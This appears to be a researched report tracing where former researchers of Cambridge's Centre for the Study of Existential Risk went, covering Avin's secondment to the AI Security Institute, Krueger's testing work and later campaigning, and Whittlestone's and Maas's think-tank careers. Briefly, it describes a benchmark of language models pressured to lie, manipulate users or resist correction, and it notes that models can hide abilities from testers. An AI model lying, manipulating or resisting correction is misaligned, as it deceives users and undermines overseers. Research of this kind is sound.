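# Where researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk went: government, think tanks and AI companies

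## Who counts as a CSER alumnus, and where the listed alumni went

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University studies risks of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilisation. Martin Rees, then Astronomer Royal, founded it in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. Its research covers biological risks, environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Some of the people who worked there on AI have since taken posts in government, think tanks and AI companies, where much of AI policy is developed.

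In a progress report of February 2020, CSER listed three goals: to understand existential risk, to develop strategies for reducing it, and "field-building", which meant fostering a global community of academics, technologists and policymakers. Most of what it reported under field-building was lectures, visiting scholars and academic talks, and it mentioned careers mainly in passing. Four researchers had visited the previous summer, and CSER listed among the results that one of them, Amritha Jayanti, wrote a report on lethal autonomous weapons with CSER's Shahar Avin and secured a position at Harvard's Belfer Center. Whether CSER deserves credit for a job like this depends first on how close the person was to the centre, which is often hard to establish.

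### CSER, CFI and AI:FAR

Deciding who counts as a CSER alumnus is hard partly because CSER is closely tied to other Cambridge institutions. In 2016 it launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a separate Cambridge centre that works only on AI. The Leverhulme Trust funded CFI with a £10 million grant, and the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) lists CFI partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. CSER and CFI jointly run AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme on the long-term effects of AI that includes work with government and industry on putting policy recommendations into practice. Both centres are also part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which the university launched in 2023.

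A researcher on the AI side of CSER could therefore hold a title at CFI, work on an AI:FAR project and draw a CSER salary, and could accurately be described as coming from any of the three. For example, *John Burden*, a profile from the institute's third centre, the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), lists posts at both CFI and CSER for Burden, a computer scientist who evaluates AI systems. If each centre counts such a career among its successes, the same person is counted two or three times. When CSER is credited with an AI researcher's later work, CFI could nearly always claim credit too.

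### Four kinds of tie

Besides the overlap between centres, a person's role at CSER affects whether they count as an alumnus. Former staff held a paid job there and left. Staff on secondment work temporarily for another body and normally return to their Cambridge job. Avin, who spent time in the UK government, is the main example. Research affiliates have a formal link to CSER but hold their main post elsewhere, as was true of Allan Dafoe and David Krueger in January 2025. The founders are a fourth group.

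Only former staff and staff on secondment can provide evidence that CSER trained someone for a later post. They spent paid working time on the centre's projects, alongside its senior people, before taking the other job, so their careers before and after CSER can be compared. An affiliate learns mostly from their main employer, and CSER may well have offered the affiliation because the person was already established. The founders shaped CSER and had made their names before it existed, Rees as an astronomer and Tallinn by helping to build Skype. Affiliates and founders may still contribute a great deal to what the centre achieves, for instance through introductions and joint papers, but that is evidence about CSER's network rather than its training. Even a paid post at CSER doesn't by itself prove that the centre trained someone, since some staff arrive with their careers well under way.

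The labels in public profiles make these ties unclear. Of the 29 people CSER listed as alumni in January 2025, 20 were also research affiliates. "Research affiliate" covers both Alexandru Marcoci, a former senior research associate, and Dafoe, for whom CSER listed no former staff post. Affiliates also move into staff posts. S. M. Amadae was on the affiliate list that January and became CSER's director in March. Charlotte Hammer, also on that list, is one of the new assistant professors ITH later announced.

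### The 29 listed alumni

CSER's team page, as it stood on 20 January 2025, is the best available list of former staff, with 29 names. Sixteen had been research associates, a grade the centre gave to postdoctoral researchers. The others were six research assistants, four senior research associates, two executive directors and an academic programme manager. The list leaves out anyone who left after that date, and at least one person on it has since come back.

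Sorted by present field, with a place given only where a first-hand profile or publication supports it, the list looks like this:

| Present field | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 4 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Alexandru Marcoci, Jess Whittlestone, Matthijs Maas |
| Other AI research | 1 | John Burden |
| Other risk research | 0 confirmed | |
| Other academic work | 0 confirmed | |
| Elsewhere | 0 confirmed | |
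| Unknown (not checked) | 24 | the rest of the list |

"Not checked" means that nobody looked for current profiles for those 24 entries, many of which surely have one. The zeros also come from gaps in the checking, so they aren't evidence of where people went.

The table shows that at least four of the 29, or about 14%, work on AI governance. It doesn't give a useful upper limit, because the other 24 could be working in any field. The five known cases also don't show that four in five CSER alumni go into AI governance, since all five had worked on AI at Cambridge and stayed in the field. Of the four who work on AI governance, only Whittlestone and Maas have left the university, both for think tanks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Marcoci hold posts in Cambridge.

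Many of the other 24 worked on subjects other than AI. In the 2020 report, CSER described Sabin Roman's mathematical model of army size, territory and coinage in the Western Roman Empire, and Ellen Quigley's work on responsible investment. Julius Weitzdörfer had written on how law should treat households that a disaster leaves in financial distress, and Patrick Kaczmarek on whether human extinction would wrong our ancestors. Gorm Shackelford led a project that used volunteers and machine learning to keep a bibliography of the field up to date. It would be odd to expect ministries' AI teams to recruit heavily from this group, or to fault CSER if none did. A fair success rate for the centre's AI training would count only its AI researchers, but the team page does not sort people by subject.

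### Did Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden leave Cambridge?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has hardly moved. He was CSER's founding executive director, helped the founders set it up between 2013 and 2015, led its main research projects until 2020 and was acting director from 2021 to 2023. When the historian Matthew Connelly took over as director in July 2023, CSER announced that Ó hÉigeartaigh would stay and concentrate more on AI governance and safety. As of May 2026, ITH's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* lists him as associate director and programme director at CFI. He counts as a CSER alumnus although he works in the same institute as CSER and directs a programme that CSER helps to run.

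SCAI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025), a profile on the Singapore Conference on AI website dated 26 April 2025, makes the opposite error in its heading, which calls him director of CSER. CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a Cambridge profile, correctly describes him as the centre's former executive director and the director of AI:FAR. Connelly had replaced him as head of the centre 21 months before the conference, and according to ITH's *Sonja Amadae*, Amadae was the director by April 2025. The text under the Singapore heading is accurate and almost word for word the same as the Cambridge profile. Somebody probably shortened "director of a joint programme between CSER and CFI" to just "director" and "CSER" for the heading.

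Burden's move is less certain. CSER hired him in 2020 for a project on paradigms of artificial general intelligence and their risks. By December 2024, CSER's page *John Burden* described him as a "former senior research associate". *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), published in February 2026, lists an affiliation and email address for him at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. This is good evidence that he was working with or for Prolific by then, but it doesn't show when he started or whether he still had a post in Cambridge.

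Other evidence is mixed. The CHIA profile still listed Burden at both CFI and CSER in the same month as the paper. As late as August 2026, CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* listed him as a senior research associate at the centre, but it also listed Weitzdörfer and Luke Kemp as research associates there, and CSER had counted all three as alumni 19 months earlier. ITH's *Academic staff* did not include him as of May 2026, but it also omitted Marcoci, who did have a Cambridge post, so his absence is weak evidence. Most likely, Burden left CSER by the end of 2024 and had joined Prolific by early 2026, and some Cambridge webpages were never updated. The evidence that he left CSER is firm, but the evidence that he joined Prolific is a byline.

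Marcoci left CSER and later returned. After a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics, he became a senior research associate in AI risk and foresight at CSER, and by September 2024 he was an assistant professor at the University of Nottingham. On 28 January 2025, eight days after the date of the alumni list, CSER described the Nottingham job as a past one. As of June 2026, he is an assistant professor at CSER with a particular focus on AI risk and governance, according to CSaP's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci*. He has also held a policy fellowship in the UK government's technology department, but sources disagree on its dates. The University of Cambridge's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci* dates it "since 2025", but his Nottingham profile listed a fellowship in the same department in September 2024, and CSaP lists the fellowship as a past one.

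Most of these errors make a count based on undated profiles overstate how many people are still at CSER, because institutions are slow to remove a title after someone leaves. A recent page from a new employer is better evidence of whether someone has moved than old Cambridge pages, however many there are.

### A master's course as a new route

Until recently, people usually trained at CSER by working there. There is now also a taught course, an MPhil (a one-year master's degree) in Global Risk and Resilience, which the University of Cambridge listed as starting on 1 October 2025. Marcoci directs it. Students have at least 48 hours of seminars and ten hours of individual supervision, and the university encourages them to join CSER's research seminars and reading groups. One of the course's stated aims is to help students apply what they learn in careers in government, industry, academia and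 civil society.

The course is a more deliberate attempt to place people than anything in the 2020 report. It will "credential new cohorts of researchers and practitioners", according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025), a job advertisement for a teacher on the course. Its graduates will not be alumni in the sense of former staff, and the course came too late to affect any of the careers on the January 2025 list. The graduates may eventually be easier to assess than former staff, because a degree has a syllabus and fixed start and end dates, which a research post often lacks.

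### Four questions for each move

A move from CSER into an influential post can mean a great deal about the centre or almost nothing. Four questions help to tell which:

1. Was the person formed at CSER, or before it?
2. Was the move direct?
3. Did the new post carry decisions?
4. Does the output of the new post trace back to work done at CSER?

According to CFI, Ó hÉigeartaigh had managed an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology from 2011, so CSER cannot have given him his start in the subject. Burden arrived in 2020 while still finishing a doctorate at York, and worked at Cambridge as a young postdoctoral researcher. But his research interests when CSER hired him already included AI safety and the generality of AI systems, so the centre gave him time and colleagues for a subject he had largely chosen.

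If a researcher did not move directly from CSER to a later job, an employer in between may have trained them. Fourteen months passed between the CSER page that called Burden a former member of staff and the paper that lists him at Prolific, and he also held a post at CFI. If Cambridge prepared him for Prolific, CFI may have contributed as much as CSER.

Policy job titles tend to sound grand, so it is easy to overlook whether a post includes the power to make decisions. An official who can delay a model's release has a power that an adviser lacks, though an adviser's good memo about the release may sometimes matter more. Marcoci's fellowship put him inside a government department. Such a fellowship is a way to inform officials, and the title alone is not evidence that he made any decisions.

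Output is the hardest of the four to establish and probably the most informative. The best evidence would be a rule, a test or a report that cites CSER research or reuses its methods. A shared subject is much weaker evidence. Petrova and Burden tested 24 language models on 904 scenarios that put pressure on a model to lie, manipulate the user or resist correction. They found that models which did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on most others. At CSER, Burden had studied how to evaluate the capability and generality of AI systems. The benchmark seems to extend that interest from what models can do to how they behave, but by 2026 many researchers who had never worked in Cambridge were building such tests.

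## UK government: Shahar Avin and David Krueger

The UK government launched the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 as the first state body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. That November, when the UK hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made the Taskforce a longer-term body called the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It became the AI Security Institute, also abbreviated AISI, on 14 February 2025. As of October 2026, it describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

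AISI tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and shares what it learns with governments, companies and the public. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator and will not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its staff can influence policy through evidence, advice and research funding, but can't order a company to do anything. Avin, who was on CSER's staff, and Krueger, who had ties to the centre but wasn't on its staff, both worked at AISI in its early days.

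### Avin and the systemic AI safety grants

On 22 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist and AISI research director, would lead the programme inside AISI with Avin, then a senior research associate at CSER, who would join on secondment. In its notes for journalists the government named only Avin as leader, so he was probably meant to do most of the day-to-day work. It also mentioned that he had once worked at Google.

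The grants were for "systemic AI safety", which the AI Security Institute (AISI) treated as a new field. Its call for proposals defined this as the effort to understand and reduce the wider risks to society from the use of AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". Much of AISI's other work concerns the models themselves. For example, testers might check whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, while a systemic safety researcher would study how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such attacks and how to protect it, perhaps with the help of AI. The government gave the example of a project that tries to stop fake images from spreading on social platforms, rather than changing the models that generate them.

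AISI opened the call in October 2024. In the first phase, it aimed to get an initial picture of the risks in important sectors, enlarge the community of researchers working on them, and find promising remedies to support later. It received more than 300 applications. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and AISI chose the 20 winners. Each received a seed grant of up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million, less than half the sum Donelan had announced.

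One grant went to Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham to develop ways of investigating and learning from AI safety incidents. Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, proposed to study how AI-generated disinformation could feed public disorder during a security incident. Yali Du at King's College London proposed to evaluate how well groups of AI agents cooperate. Another grant went to a team from Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin universities, but none of the project leads was on the lists of staff, affiliates and alumni that CSER published in January 2025, so Avin's presence doesn't seem to have led to grants for the centre's own people.

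### How much of the programme came from CSER?

The grants were close in subject to Avin's earlier research. According to CSER's *Shahar Avin*, he studied how to put risk-reduction measures into practice when uncertainty is high and the people involved have conflicting interests. He used methods from anthropology and agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many interacting decision-makers. According to an older speaker biography, Scarela's *Dr. Shahar Avin*, he had also been studying how progress in AI affects security, environmental and systemic risks. He had written a report with Elizabeth Seger and others on threats to informed decision-making in democracies, a concern that reappears in the disinformation projects. He had also advised on policy before, co-writing a briefing paper with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, in August 2023.

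CSER can claim some credit for what Avin knew about the social risks of AI, but his best preparation for running a grants programme was the doctorate he did before he went there. He wrote his thesis in Cambridge's department of history and philosophy of science, on how to allocate public money to research projects rationally.

AISI also drew directly on at least one paper with a CSER connection. In the call, it said it wanted to know what risks could emerge when AI agents interact "in the wild", and cited *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), whose 22 authors included Burden and Krueger. The paper identifies four characteristics that tend to make an AI system more agentic, meaning roughly that it acts with less human control. AISI went on to fund at least three projects on how AI agents compete or cooperate, at Edinburgh, Leeds and King's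 College London.

The citation doesn't prove much, though. It was one of eight in the call, and only two of the paper's authors were on CSER's lists in January 2025. Many researchers elsewhere were also worried about interacting agents by 2024. AISI didn't name the call's writers, so it's unclear whether Avin chose the reference.

Avin's influence over the money is also hard to measure. Donelan announced the overall budget, and UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, ran the outside review. AISI made the final choice of projects, which gave the programme's leaders a chance to shape a young field. But AISI announced the winners under its new name, so the announcement probably came after mid-February 2025, and Avin may have left by then.

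### Avin's return to Cambridge

Avin still has a post at CSER and has most likely returned to it full-time, though no dated source records the end of his secondment. CSER listed him among its full-time staff in January 2025, but he could still have been on secondment then.

The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Shahar Avin* gives better evidence, listing him in 2026 as an assistant research professor at CSER. The profile's only date is a copyright line, which many websites update automatically, but his title differs from the one he held in January 2025, so somebody has edited the entry since then. The institute's *People* also names Amadae as CSER's director, so that page has changed since March 2025. Neither page rules out that Avin still does some work for AISI.

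If Avin did return, the secondment may have influenced CSER as much as it did the government. He would have brought back first-hand knowledge of how officials choose and fund research, which is useful for his work on how to put safety measures into practice.

### Krueger at the Taskforce

Krueger had the more senior title but is a much weaker example of CSER's training. He says he was a research director at the Taskforce from September to December 2023. In the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), thanked him for "a brilliant six months" of help in setting it up. The extra two months may include informal work before he had the title, or Hogarth may have rounded up.

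In *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, a University of Cambridge interview from November 2023, Krueger said that he and his colleagues were building technical infrastructure to support governance, including methods for evaluating AI systems. Developers mostly tested their own models at the time, and he wanted the government involved so that they would no longer "mark their own homework". He also said that testers might miss a dangerous ability that a new way of prompting the model would bring out, and that a model might behave differently once someone had trained it further or connected it to other tools.

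The job was important because companies had just agreed to let governments test their next models before release, and someone had to work out how to do it. Krueger's Cambridge post was in the Department of Engineering, where he led a research group on deep learning and AI safety. He was only a research affiliate at CSER and didn't learn how to do this work there.

David Krueger has a mathematics degree from Reed College in the United States and a master's and a doctorate from the University of Montreal, according to a profile by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. His supervisors and collaborators at Montreal included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

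Even Krueger's concern about extinction predated his association with CSER. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he discovered deep learning through Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures in 2012, the year CSER was founded, and went to Montreal already worried that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. He said he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that hardly any had thought about it.

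CSER probably did help Krueger in smaller ways. He and Avin both appeared in the videos of its 2022 conference, and his affiliation with the centre put him in contact with people who took extinction risk seriously when many machine learning researchers didn't. But there is no sign that he needed CSER to become a candidate for the Taskforce, since he already ran an AI safety group at Cambridge.

### From testing AI to campaigning against it

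When Krueger left AISI, Hogarth wrote that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy, and he has since done both. By 2025 he had moved back to Montreal, where CIFAR appointed him to one of its AI chairs. *David Scott Krueger*, a profile from Quebec's AI institute, Mila, still listed him in November 2026 as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a core academic member of Mila. As worded, the profile also describes him as a "core academic member" of CSER, which would be surprising for an affiliate.

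In November 2025 Krueger launched Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence. In his launch post, *AI is not inevitable* (2025), he proposed that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He argued that this is feasible because only a few suppliers can produce such chips, and that governments could check whether others were complying. He compared it to controlling nuclear weapons, but said it had the advantage that nobody has built a superintelligence yet. He was Evitable's founding chief executive as of January 2026, according to *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026).

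In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to slow down. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* that Krueger welcomed the call but thought it much too weak, and that he now wanted "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development".

That goes far beyond AISI's remit, which is to measure risks and inform other people's decisions. But it follows from doubts he expressed while he worked there. He later told the Canadian committee that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, better testing alone can't make it safe to build superintelligence. The argument draws partly on his work on evaluations and on more than a decade of worrying about extinction. CSER works on the same risk, but nothing in Krueger's career suggests that he got his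 view from the centre.

### Where AISI found its senior staff

AISI recruited most of its early leaders from AI companies and from universities other than Cambridge. In February 2024 Hogarth announced that Geoffrey Irving would join as a research director from Google DeepMind, where he had led a team working on aligning advanced AI with human intentions. Summerfield came from Oxford, and Jade Leung had already arrived from OpenAI. Irving, Summerfield and Yarin Gal, another academic, made up the new team of three research directors. Krueger was leaving just as AISI settled on its longer-term leadership.

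Hogarth judged success mainly by the team's combined years of work on frontier AI, which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. This helps to explain why CSER supplied so few people. It had philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers who knew a lot about catastrophic risk, but few people who had built large models. The one member of its staff known to have joined AISI went to run grants on AI's effects on society, where a broad background was more useful.

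Nitarshan Rajkumar's Cambridge connection did matter, but it wasn't a CSER post, and he was not on CSER's lists of staff, affiliates or alumni in January 2025. He probably did more to create AISI than either Avin or Krueger. Rajkumar advised Donelan and did the first hiring for the Taskforce with Hogarth in July 2023. He had co-written the paper on agentic systems with Krueger and Burden, so he may have brought Krueger in. When he left the civil service in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* also credited him with a leading part in the AI Safety Summit. By 2025 he was a vice chair for the European Union's code of practice on AI, according to the AI Security Forum, a conference on the security of AI systems.

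Konstantin Sietzy, a later appointee, is a deputy director who leads one of AISI's research units. He spent nearly a decade at the consultancy McKinsey and then worked briefly with the EU's AI Office, according to aidaq.berlin's *Konstantin Sietzy*.

As of late 2026, Marcoci is the only other person from CSER's staff with a confirmed role in the UK government's AI work, through his policy fellowship in AISI's parent department. There could be others among the unchecked alumni, since Hogarth counted 23 technical researchers at AISI in early 2024 but named only a few of its staff, and a former CSER research assistant in a junior post would be easy to miss.

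## Think tanks: Jess Whittlestone and Matthijs Maas

Jess Whittlestone left Cambridge for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the London think tank that Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther set up in 2020. Matthijs Maas went to what is now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research body. Both had worked in AI:FAR. People in these jobs publish and advise, but officials can ignore them, so their effect on policy is hard to establish. Whittlestone's and Maas's ideas are easier to trace, because each described a research agenda in an interview with CSER before leaving.

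### Whittlestone's training

Whittlestone came to AI through work with government. She studied maths and philosophy at Oxford, then did a doctorate in behavioural science at Warwick on what it means to call people rational. In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), she said she spent a year of the doctorate working part-time for the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve public policy. There she advised government departments on data science and machine learning, and was struck by how keen officials were on tools they didn't really understand. In early 2018 she applied for a postdoctoral position in AI policy at CFI. She then worked across CFI and CSER, and became deputy director of AI:FAR.

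Whittlestone arrived with some experience of government and an interest in AI, but her career in AI policy research began in Cambridge. By the time she left four years later, she had published widely and advised two government bodies on AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Office for AI. She is therefore a better example of Cambridge training than Avin or Krueger, though CFI deserves at least as much credit for that training as CSER, since CFI advertised the job.

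In 2021 Whittlestone thought that most work on the long-term risks of AI focused too narrowly on systems that match or exceed human intelligence and escape our control. She and Sam Clarke were mapping how less capable AI could contribute to extreme risk. She also wanted to know which techniques still in the lab would become products within five to ten years, because some harms could be foreseen that far ahead, with enough time to prepare for them. She wanted a much wider range of people to help decide what kind of future with AI would be desirable. Her most practical concern was that developers knew far more about AI than governments did, and she argued that governments needed to get better at monitoring its progress.

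### Advising officials before the Bletchley summit

CLTR hired Whittlestone directly from Cambridge as head of AI policy, starting in March 2022. She and Gabriella Overödder, the operations manager, were its first two hires beyond the founders, and CLTR planned to have a team of six by that summer. Whittlestone's job was to develop recommendations on AI and get senior policymakers to take notice of them.

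By 2023 Whittlestone was spending much of her time advising UK officials on the technical details behind AI policy, according to a TIME profile published shortly before the Bletchley summit. She had also taken part in unofficial diplomacy with Chinese AI researchers. That July, the White House had persuaded several AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments. Whittlestone called these a good start but wanted the summit to move beyond "just relying on pinky promises from companies" towards real accountability.

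She got only part of this. Representatives of more than 25 territories, including China, signed a declaration at the summit on working together on safe AI, according to *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But AISI, which the UK set up at the same time, couldn't enforce anything, and the companies' agreement to testing was another voluntary promise.

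Whittlestone also encouraged officials to involve AI ethics experts in the summit. She told TIME that extreme risks were getting a lot more attention and that she almost worried this had gone too far, at the expense of inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power. Although she works mostly on extreme risks, this concern fits her 2021 argument that AI could do enormous damage without being superintelligent, since some of that damage may come through these slower changes to society. She had also co-written a paper arguing that it is unhelpful to separate near-term from long-term risks.

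Whittlestone also co-wrote evidence for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into AI governance, as described in CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*. The submission recommended that the UK back up its regulators with outside expertise that could spot gaps in the rules, and work with other countries on shared risks. It also argued that extreme risks might call for rules that apply across all sectors and anticipate new capabilities. This last point was the most critical of the government's plan at the time, which was to leave AI mostly to existing regulators, each in its own sector.

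### Why she works outside industry

Whittlestone thinks many people who work on AI safety and governance are exposed to conflicts of interest because they have jobs in the industry. She wants to take extreme risks seriously without having such a conflict. She is also sceptical of the common argument that development should continue because it will soon bring big benefits for society. She told TIME that companies keep promising these benefits, but she doesn't think they have substantiated the claim well.

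Policy advisers outside the AI companies lack much of the information they need about new models, because only the companies have it. Whittlestone has worked on safety policy with prominent AI companies, and co-wrote the 2023 paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with some of their researchers. But she avoids taking a salary from a company whose products she may have to criticise, which seems a reasonable limit. Working from outside may explain why her policy work has kept returning to ways of making companies share what they know.

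### The August 2023 briefing paper

This concern is prominent in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed set of proposals from her time at CLTR. The paper set out a framework for UK policymakers three months before the summit. The Alan Turing Institute's security centre published it jointly with CLTR. Whittlestone and Avin were two of its five authors, and Avin worked on it as a consultant for CLTR while on CSER's staff.

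The framework divides the life of an AI system into three stages: design and training, immediate use, and longer-term spread through society. The main idea is that governments should deal with a risk at the stage where it first arises. If a general-purpose model has a dangerous ability, for example, it is better to act while the developer is training and testing it than to leave the problem to the regulator of every sector that later uses it. The paper groups its recommendations under three goals:

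- **Visibility:** developers should report more about their models to regulators, and the government should collect and analyse AI incidents systematically and track trends such as job losses.
- **Best practice:** the government should work with industry and civil society on assessments before a model's release and monitoring requirements after it. It should also promote training methods that protect privacy, and coordinate work on watermarks for AI-generated content.
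- **Incentives and enforcement:** the government should invest in AI assurance, meaning audits and other checks that show whether a system is trustworthy. It should bar autonomous agents from functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent, and explore licensing, registration and legal liability for developers.

### Did the government adopt any of it?

The government has done several things that resemble these recommendations, but none is known to have come from the paper. AISI's testing of new models is the closest match to the recommended pre-release assessments. But the Taskforce was already hiring a month before the paper appeared, so the government had by then decided to build a testing body.

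Assurance is a similar case. The government has set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund and given regulators another £2.7 million to improve their AI capability, according to TechRound, a technology news site. Janjeva and colleagues had recommended such investment, but they were mostly encouraging officials to continue. They described it as building on an existing British strength, and cited a plan for an assurance industry that the government had published in 2021.

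The paper recommended a systematic way of collecting and sharing reports of AI incidents. Avin's grants programme at AISI included Macrae's project on AI incidents, and Avin may well have brought the idea to AISI from the paper. However, AISI paid for research into the problem rather than for a reporting system.

The paper asked the government only to explore options for licensing, registration and liability, but the UK still has no dedicated AI law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of AI models (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). In May 2026, the government left an AI bill out of its plans for new laws (Society for Computers and Law, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). As of 2 December 2026, the government wants an international agreement on safeguards first and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get one (Business Quarter,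 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

Janjeva and colleagues advised nearly the reverse. They thought domestic and global policy would reinforce each other, but that Britain would be more persuasive abroad if it had already tried measures at home and could show how well they worked. The government's order also has some merit, since a company that dislikes one country's rules can threaten to go elsewhere, a danger the paper discusses.

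The paper's ideas have their best chance of being adopted through a clause that the government added to its proposals for a cyber security law in October 2026. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The government would see much more of what developers are doing and would no longer depend on their goodwill. But the clause came three years and a change of government after the paper, and many other people had asked for such powers in the meantime.

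### Tracing the paper back to Cambridge

The paper's links to earlier work at Cambridge are easier to show than its effect on government. Its proposal for developers to share information with officials addresses the gap in knowledge that Whittlestone had described in 2021. It also suggests holding citizens' assemblies and public demonstrations before disruptive technologies are released, which is close to her earlier research on involving the public. It cites *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report that Avin co-led, for the idea of paying outsiders to find flaws in AI systems.

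These ideas were not unique to CSER, and three of the five authors had no evident connection with it. Whittlestone and Nikhil Mulani, another of the five, had already proposed an information-sharing scheme in June 2023 on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Still, the proposals share much more than a subject with Whittlestone's Cambridge research. She took specific concerns from that research and turned them into proposals a minister could use, which is what CLTR had hired her to do.

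### Is she still head of AI policy?

Whittlestone is probably no longer CLTR's head of AI policy. GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* and a profile at CSER still give her that title, but GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs* names Hobbs as CLTR's director of AI policy. A small think tank could employ both a head and a director of AI policy, but that would be unusual, and profiles on other organisations' websites are often out of date. Whittlestone is reportedly now a senior adviser at CLTR, which would explain Hobbs's title, but this is unconfirmed, as is the date of any change. She led CLTR's AI policy work from March 2022 until at least the second half of 2023.

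### CLTR's founders and *Future Proof*

CLTR already had ties to CSER when it hired Whittlestone. Mercer and Dannreuther, both CSER research affiliates with experience of government, had set it up to connect policymakers with academics who study long-term dangers, and CSER was one of the few places that had such academics. Mercer, a lawyer by training, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to CSER's *Angus Mercer*. Dannreuther had held posts in seven government departments, the last of them as a Cabinet Office strategy consultant, and led CLTR's dealings with academics, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*.

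Mercer and Dannreuther had also already written with Whittlestone. In 2021 they published *Future Proof*, a report on how the UK could become more resilient to extreme risks, with nine co-authors. CSER lists Whittlestone among them, along with Haydn Belfield, another CSER researcher, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on existential risk. Jade Leung, who was later at AISI, was also an author. *Future Proof* offered the government the experts' help as well as their recommendations, and Rees publicly welcomed it.

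This makes Whittlestone's appointment weaker evidence that outside employers value training at CSER. Her new bosses knew her work at first hand and had ties to the centre themselves. But it also shows how CSER could affect policy without placing anyone in government. Former officials knew whom to talk to in Whitehall, and CSER's researchers gave them ideas to present. Avin, in turn, got practice in writing for ministers by consulting for CLTR before his secondment.

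### Maas and CSER's early influence

CSER seems to have influenced Maas most before it employed him. He told CSER that his concern about technological catastrophe began around 2013, when he was a master's student in Edinburgh and read Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, a history of near-accidents with nuclear weapons. In 2014, before CSER had taken on its first postdoctoral researchers, Maas was working at a Dutch think tank. He went to a workshop in Amsterdam that year given by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who persuaded him that nuclear war was one of many extreme risks.

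Maas turned his attention to AI through the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where he was a research assistant, and the Oxford network that became GovAI. Then in 2016 he gave a student talk at CSER's first conference on catastrophic risk, about what the control of nuclear weapons could teach people hoping to control military AI. There he met Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, and their conversations led him to do a doctorate on AI governance under Liu.

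Maas warned that any account of his path would be a story he had pieced together afterwards. His account also appeared on his employer's website, where people tend to be generous. But he named the workshop, the conference and the person he met, and people don't usually misremember a chance meeting with a future supervisor. If he is right, that conference helped his career more than many research posts would have.

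Maas joined CSER as a research associate, probably in October 2020, and worked in AI:FAR. CSER's page *Matthijs Maas* lists his next post as senior research fellow and head of AI research at the Legal Priorities Project, now LawAI. He apparently went there directly, and had recommended the project's research agenda to readers while still at CSER. As of August 2026 he is a senior research fellow at LawAI, according to LawAI's page *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, and an associate fellow at CFI.

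His subjects have changed little along the way:

| Subject | Before CSER | At CSER | At LawAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | The 2016 talk on arms control | How military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe | Not among his listed specialities |
| AI's effect on international law | Part of his work in Copenhagen | Continued | Still a speciality |
| Governance that adapts to new technology | Early ideas in Copenhagen | His main theme | Still a speciality |

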